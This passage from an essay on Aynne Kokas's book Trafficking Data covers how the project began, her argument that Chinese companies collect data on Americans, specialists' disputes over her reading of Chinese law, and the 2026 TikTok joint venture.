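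The leading example in *Platform Patrol* was an American company in China, but Kokas's new project was about Chinese companies gathering data in the United States through entertainment and household technology. One case was the dating app Grindr, which CFIUS had ordered its Chinese owner to sell by June 2020. Kokas pointed out that the owner would already have the data collected up to the sale, so the order could only limit what it acquired afterward. She had identified the same weakness in CFIUS two years earlier, but this case involved intimate information about individuals.

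Kokas continued to address the trade gap in this project. Rural American broadband companies had bought equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei because it was the cheapest, and Kokas noted the argument that Chinese subsidies had made those prices possible. She told Breiner she was writing to show how the American market let state-subsidized companies enter and collect data on a large scale.

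Two undated biographies of Kokas give other working titles. Her CNAS biography lists "Data Trafficking: The United States, China, and the Global Battle for Data Security", whose subtitle is almost identical to that of the 2018 article. Her SSRC biography lists "Border Patrol on the Digital Frontier", a study that also covered Japan. That title resembles *Platform Patrol*, which suggests that it was the earlier version, but nothing confirms the order.

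### WeChat and the VPN office

When the book came out in 2022, Kokas traced it to her own experiences researching China. She told the online magazine Coda Story that she had needed the messaging app to talk to Chinese sources. She said this became "a very meta experience", because using WeChat exposed her to the kind of surveillance she was writing about. She eventually decided that she couldn't keep the app on her personal phone.

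The interviewer places this ten years earlier, in about 2012, but surveillance of users was not yet a main subject of Kokas's published work at that time. Her Douban report was about selling films, and in the Baker Institute paper she named Weixin, the Chinese version of WeChat, as a sign of how innovative Chinese companies had become. She may well have been uneasy about the app in private.

Her other account concerns a company that sold virtual private networks (VPNs), which let people in China get past the Great Firewall by sending their traffic through servers elsewhere. In an interview for SpyCast's *Trafficking Data* (2022), a podcast from the International Spy Museum in Washington, Kokas said she had trouble getting online as a Fulbright scholar in China and worked in the company's offices. She said this was "in some ways" why she wrote the book. The author biography at the bookseller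 Parnassus Books states without qualification that she first conceived of the book at the company.

Kokas's Fulbright year was 2008–2009, roughly a decade before the project had a known title, and her talks from that year were about films and fan culture. Later in the podcast, she says she used a VPN for research in 2013, when she spent part of the summer in Shanghai. She may have been describing two different visits. The later visit would fit her written work much better as the origin of the book, because by then she was lecturing on the Great Firewall and preparing the Baker Institute paper.

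## Trafficking Data (2022) and the dispute over its evidence

Oxford University Press published *Trafficking Data* in November 2022. In it, Kokas argues that loose American rules and strict Chinese ones together let the Chinese government benefit from data that companies collect about Americans. The book won a gold medal in the 2023 IPPY Awards for independent publishing and a bronze in the Axiom Business Book Awards. The three specialists who debated the book in 2023 accepted most of what Kokas wrote about the United States, but two thought she had misjudged how Chinese law works.

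### What counts as data trafficking

Kokas chose "trafficking" over a neutral term such as "data transfer" because she wanted a word that suggested coercion, deception and the abuse of people in a weak position (Zeng 2024, *Aynne Kokas, Trafficking Data*). She also distinguishes trafficking from migration and theft (Jaisingh 2025, *When Data becomes Statecraft*). Data migrates when it moves under public rules, as in the European Union and Japan, where people can trace their information and ask for its removal. It is stolen when someone takes it with no regard for the law, and trafficked when a company moves it under terms of service that users accepted but probably did not understand.

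Short definitions of "data trafficking" differ somewhat. The Library of Congress describes it as the "illicit" movement of data through commercial platforms for national political gain. In her 2023 testimony to the China commission, Kokas called it the "uncontrolled" movement of commercial data across borders through government pressure. She did not mention governments when she explained the term to Coda Story. She said it would be data trafficking if she signed up for TikTok in the United States and found that someone had accessed her data in another country.

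These definitions cover different cases. Much of the data transfer Kokas describes broke no American law, so "illicit" applies only as a moral judgment. The Coda Story definition would also cover an American company whose staff in California looked up a Brazilian customer's account. The definition in the testimony is the most useful because it specifies what the government does, but it is also the hardest to prove a case under, since officials rarely apply pressure in public.

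Kokas defines digital sovereignty as a country's control over its own digital infrastructure, technologies and data. She told Coda Story that China's cyber sovereignty is broader because it extends to any digital space that a country touches.

### From American users to Beijing

Kokas's argument begins with gaps in American law. When she testified, the United States had no general law on personal data, only laws for particular sectors and states. HIPAA, the health privacy law, did not cover commercial DNA tests or smart watches. The children's privacy law covered only information that children under 13 gave out themselves, so it did not appear to protect what a smart speaker collected about a whole household. Data brokers could buy and sell much of the data these laws left out, and banks could make a bankrupt company sell its customers' data. Kokas thinks Chinese companies learned from the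 American companies that grew rich under these rules. TikTok, for instance, was legally based in the Cayman Islands, which she called a classic American way of escaping scrutiny.

Chinese law reaches much further. Under the 2021 Data Security Law, regulators can review any activity that might affect national security, and Kokas says that category is neither fixed nor transparent. The 2020 national security law for Hong Kong applies to acts committed outside Hong Kong. Companies with business in China therefore have to consider how officials there might view what they do abroad. Kokas argues that unclear rules make them more cautious, since it is safest to assume the strictest reading.

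A company caught between the two systems will usually follow the government more likely to punish it. Kokas's main example is Zoom, the American video-call company, which in 2020 closed the accounts of activists in the United States and China who had held an online memorial for the victims of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Zoom said it was following Chinese law. According to Jaisingh, the company had more than 700 engineers in China. The US Justice Department charged an employee based there, but Zoom itself faced no penalty. The case is good evidence that an American company will apply Chinese rules to people outside China, but it involves only one company and a result the Chinese government cared a great deal about.

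Kokas concludes that data about Americans becomes available to the Chinese government and adds to what she calls a "national data corpus". In her view, the data is valuable because of its scale, since data on everyone in a state can be used to map how a society works. She does not think officials want to read most people's messages, although activists for Hong Kong, Tibet and the Uyghurs are targeted individually.

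Kokas also gives an economic reason for concern. Developers need large data sets to train AI systems, and the unequal market access she had complained of since 2014 gives Chinese companies an advantage in getting them. She told Coda Story that the issue was therefore partly "what types of products you can build". TikTok is a persuasive example, since its recommendations depend on data about its users. The argument is weaker for AI in general, because developers also need computing power and skilled researchers, and a data set about refrigerators will not help much with a language model.

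### GE Appliances and Baidu

Refrigerators also matter to Kokas because the Chinese manufacturer Haier bought GE Appliances in 2016 for $5.4 billion and then launched a line of internet-connected GE products. These send data to apps developed by Haier's American subsidiary. In the testimony, Kokas adds that Haier's U+ Connect platform collects data from all connected GE appliances, and that Haier stores this data using TianGong, a system run by the Chinese internet company Baidu. She concludes that GE Appliances has become part of China's data storage system.

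The purchase and the connected appliances are well documented, but the evidence for the storage claim is weaker. Kokas cites a March 2018 news brief about a partnership between Baidu and Haier on smart-home products. That partnership does not by itself establish that data from appliances in the United States goes to Baidu, since Haier might have used the system only in China.

The last step is also an inference. Chinese officials might order Haier or Baidu to hand over the data, but Kokas gives no example of this happening. She told the commission only that the United States was "taking a risk" that Chinese law would force companies to share it. Jaisingh leaves out the uncertainty and writes that the purchase "tethered American kitchens to China's Baidu-run cloud".

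Kokas's case is stronger on farming, where she also worries about dependence. The state-owned ChemChina bought Syngenta, a seed and pesticide business, for $43 billion in 2017. Syngenta's AgriEdge software helped manage 10.5 million acres of American farmland in 2021. Farmers would have trouble if ChemChina withdrew the service, whether or not data was being secretly transferred, although ChemChina would lose a valuable business by doing so.

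### Data flow stabilization wedges

Kokas proposes "data stabilization", which would keep data moving between countries but under predictable rules. She does not want the United States to copy China's data localization. She expects stabilization only to make the problem manageable.

She borrowed the method from Stephen Pacala and Robert Socolow, who proposed dealing with climate change through "stabilization wedges", a set of partial measures that together keep emissions from rising. Kokas calls her own measures "data flow stabilization wedges". The Council on Foreign Relations' *‘How China Is Winning the Battle for Digital Sovereignty’*, a review by Charles Dunst, lists several of them:

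- better corporate governance and reporting on data
- technical standards set by the private sector
- stock indices that take account of how companies handle data
- digital property rights
- anti-corruption laws
- data standards written into trade agreements

The comparison with climate policy explains why Kokas prefers small steps. Consumers and companies benefit now from cheap products and loose rules, while the harms come later and fall on everyone, so waiting for one sweeping law could mean doing nothing. But Kokas has no unit like the tons of carbon that Pacala and Socolow used to measure their wedges and add them up, so nobody can say how many of her wedges would be enough, or whether a stock index would do as much as a privacy law.

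Dunst admires the book but doubts that companies would improve their reporting unless the government made them, and considers the trade proposal even less realistic given American hostility to trade deals. Jaisingh finds the idea of stabilization compelling but abstract, because Kokas does not explain how countries with competing interests would cooperate.

### The *Asia Policy* roundtable

The most detailed criticism appeared in July 2023 in the journal *Asia Policy*, where three specialists reviewed the book and Kokas replied (Weinstein, Schaefer and colleagues (2023), in *Aynne Kokas’s Trafficking Data*). Emily Weinstein, who researched US-China technology competition at Georgetown University, was the most favorable. She praised Kokas for explaining how the openness of the American economy had become a weakness. In 2013, for example, the Chinese company BGI was able to buy Complete Genomics,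 which likely helped it become a leader in genetic sequencing. Weinstein also liked that Kokas criticized both governments, but she did not check Kokas's account of Chinese law in detail.

Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the Beijing consultancy Trivium China, agreed that the lack of a federal privacy law left Americans exposed, and called this an argument that "very much needs to be made". But she found that Kokas had repeatedly misdescribed China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law. According to the book, the law makes companies store their data on servers run by the Chinese government. Schaefer said that no Chinese data law requires this. Some companies must keep certain data inside China and submit to security inspections, but they can use private servers and often do.

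She thought Kokas had probably confused data localization with a separate rule that restricts foreign ownership of data centers, so that a foreign cloud company needs a Chinese partner. The partner doesn't have to be state-owned. Microsoft and Amazon both chose private companies, while Apple chose a state-owned one. Kokas also wrote that Tesla had to put its data on government-run servers, but the articles she cited reported only that Tesla had opened a data center in Shanghai and that nobody knew how it hosted the data.

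Kokas had already been inconsistent about this in her 2018 article on Apple, and she repeated the stronger claim in an interview with The Diplomat shortly before the book came out. Others then repeated it. In his review for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dunst wrote that the Cybersecurity Law had made Grindr's Chinese owner store its data on government-run servers, leaving Beijing in charge of sensitive information about millions of Americans. If Schaefer is right, the law did not give the government this data, and officials would have had to get it from the company. Schaefer did accept that large private data centers in China often have ties to local governments or state investors, so the practical difference may be smaller than the legal one.

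Schaefer also disputed Kokas's account of China's social credit system. Kokas wrote that it draws on data from private apps, including dating profiles and payments, but Schaefer said it combines only records that government agencies hold, such as tax payments and legal penalties. Schaefer blamed such mistakes partly on relying too much on English-language media, although Kokas was trained to work with Chinese sources.

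Kokas and Schaefer were each partly right about WeChat. Kokas had written that the app censors users outside China, citing a 2020 report by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Schaefer replied that the report had found no censorship of conversations between users abroad. WeChat did monitor the files they exchanged and used them to improve its censorship inside China. Kokas responded that anyone who first registered with a mainland Chinese number remains subject to the Chinese terms of service and political censorship, even after switching to a foreign number. That would include many students and migrants. Her original claim was therefore true of these users, but too broad because it also covered people who had registered abroad.

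Paul Triolo, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, made the more basic objection that Kokas had based her account of the risks on an assumption that the Chinese government can get all the data Chinese platforms hold. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to give security agencies "technical support and assistance", but it does not mention handing over data in bulk, and the government has never published rules for carrying out its intelligence and national security laws. Triolo also wanted Kokas to specify which agencies combine the data, and for what purpose. He thought Google, Facebook, Apple and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, hold far more data than any Chinese government body and can make better use of it.

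Some of Triolo's criticism does not apply to the book. Several passages address claims by other Western commentators that he admits Kokas does not make. His claim that Chinese authorities have the same access to data as police elsewhere is also hard to accept, because he concedes that the Communist Party may investigate people for things that are not crimes in other countries. But his question about agencies is fair, and Kokas did not answer it.

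Her reply was mainly about how to act under uncertainty. American regulators, she wrote, tend to accept risks for economic benefits and deal with harm after it appears. She prefers the precautionary approach more common in Europe, where governments can act before anyone has proved harm. On this view, vague Chinese laws are a reason for caution, since nobody outside the Chinese government can tell how officials will use them. She added that once a foreign system is part of farming or communications, replacing it is slow and expensive.

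This is a reasonable answer to Triolo, who also calls the laws vague, but it does not address Schaefer's complaint that the law is clear about servers and Kokas had reported it wrongly. Kokas did not mention the servers or social credit in her reply. Even a precautionary policy needs an accurate description of the risk, or a government may spend its effort on the wrong risk. A year later, Zeng, who was broadly favorable, asked for better evidence of what a rival government would do with Americans' data and why that was worse than what Washington could do with foreigners' data.

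### The 2023 testimony and later American law

Kokas was more careful in front of Congress. On July 11, 2023, the month the roundtable appeared, she told the China commission that the Cybersecurity Law required data from critical information infrastructure "to be stored in China", without saying who ran the servers. She also limited her claim about WeChat to accounts first registered in China. She did not present either statement as a correction, so it is unclear whether Schaefer's review had prompted them.

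Her main recommendations were a national privacy law that would bring state rules into line, regulation of data brokers, and common standards for data transfers with allies such as the European Union and Japan. She wanted the United States to join the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement with rules on data, and supported the RESTRICT Act, a bill on technology from foreign adversaries. She also repeated her 2014 idea that public companies should report to the Securities and Exchange Commission on how they store data, and asked for more funding for the study of China.

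The United States has adopted part of this program. In April 2024 Congress barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other designated adversaries, and a Justice Department rule that took effect a year later restricts other bulk transfers. But the same Congress ended without passing a national privacy law or the RESTRICT Act, and the United States has not joined the CPTPP.

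### The TikTok joint venture

The package that Congress passed in April 2024 also required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban on the app. ByteDance agreed to a joint venture, which closed on January 22, 2026. In *Can the new TikTok deal really protect American democracy?* (2026), Kokas argues that the deal satisfies the limit on ByteDance's ownership but does not address the Chinese government's influence over the company. She writes that if Beijing expects Chinese companies to answer to it wherever they operate, a partial restructuring in the United States may not protect TikTok from that influence. She also thinks the deal weakens Congress, because the president's negotiators left out an issue the law was meant to settle.

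Kokas identifies the law as H.R. 7521, which the House passed by 352 votes to 65 but the Senate never voted on. Congress instead enacted a revised version as part of a larger bill, H.R. 815, which became Public Law 118-50. This small mistake does not affect her argument, since both versions aimed to end ByteDance's control.

ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the venture, just under the 20 percent at which the law treats an app as controlled by owners from a country such as China. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each took 15 percent, and affiliates of existing ByteDance investors took 30.1 percent, according to Fortune (2025). Americans hold a majority of the seven board seats. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported from an internal memo that the venture is responsible for protecting American users' data and retraining the recommendation algorithm on it, while Oracle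 checks that the venture meets the security terms.

Kokas gives few details of how Chinese influence might survive this arrangement, but others have described possible routes. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026), from Schaefer's firm, notes that ByteDance is still the largest shareholder, that TikTok's existing American companies keep the advertising and shopping businesses, and that the announcement left it unclear who owns the algorithm. The algorithm's ownership also matters legally, because the 2024 law says a sale must end cooperation with ByteDance on it. Fortune (2026) found that the deal largely followed Project Texas, ByteDance's earlier plan to store American data in the United States under outside supervision. The main change was ownership. These details support Kokas's doubts, though a minority shareholder facing an American-majority board would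 find it harder to carry out an order from Beijing than a sole owner would.

The deal also counts against Kokas's 2022 statement to The Diplomat that ByteDance could not spin off TikTok because the Chinese government had designated the algorithm a national security asset. Beijing has now let ByteDance give up most of TikTok's American business, but it remains unclear whether Beijing also let the algorithm go.

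Mike Masnick, a longtime critic of the ban, thinks the danger was exaggerated from the start. In a July 2026 post on the technology blog Techdirt, he called the alarm a "moral panic", noting that ByteDance still had its stake and that Americans were still using the same app politicians had called a security nightmare. Government lawyers had just decided that officials could use TikTok on government devices again, despite a separate law that bans it there. Masnick and Kokas both think the deal changed less than its supporters claimed, but they draw opposite conclusions. Masnick's evidence is mainly about politicians, whose loss of interest suggests that many were never very worried. It reveals little about what ByteDance or the Chinese government could do with the data.

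The House select committee on China expected TikTok's American security chief, Will Farrell, at a roundtable in August 2026, but the company pulled out. TikTok is now due to appear on December 15 to answer questions about Chinese influence on its algorithm and the protection of American users' data, according to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026).
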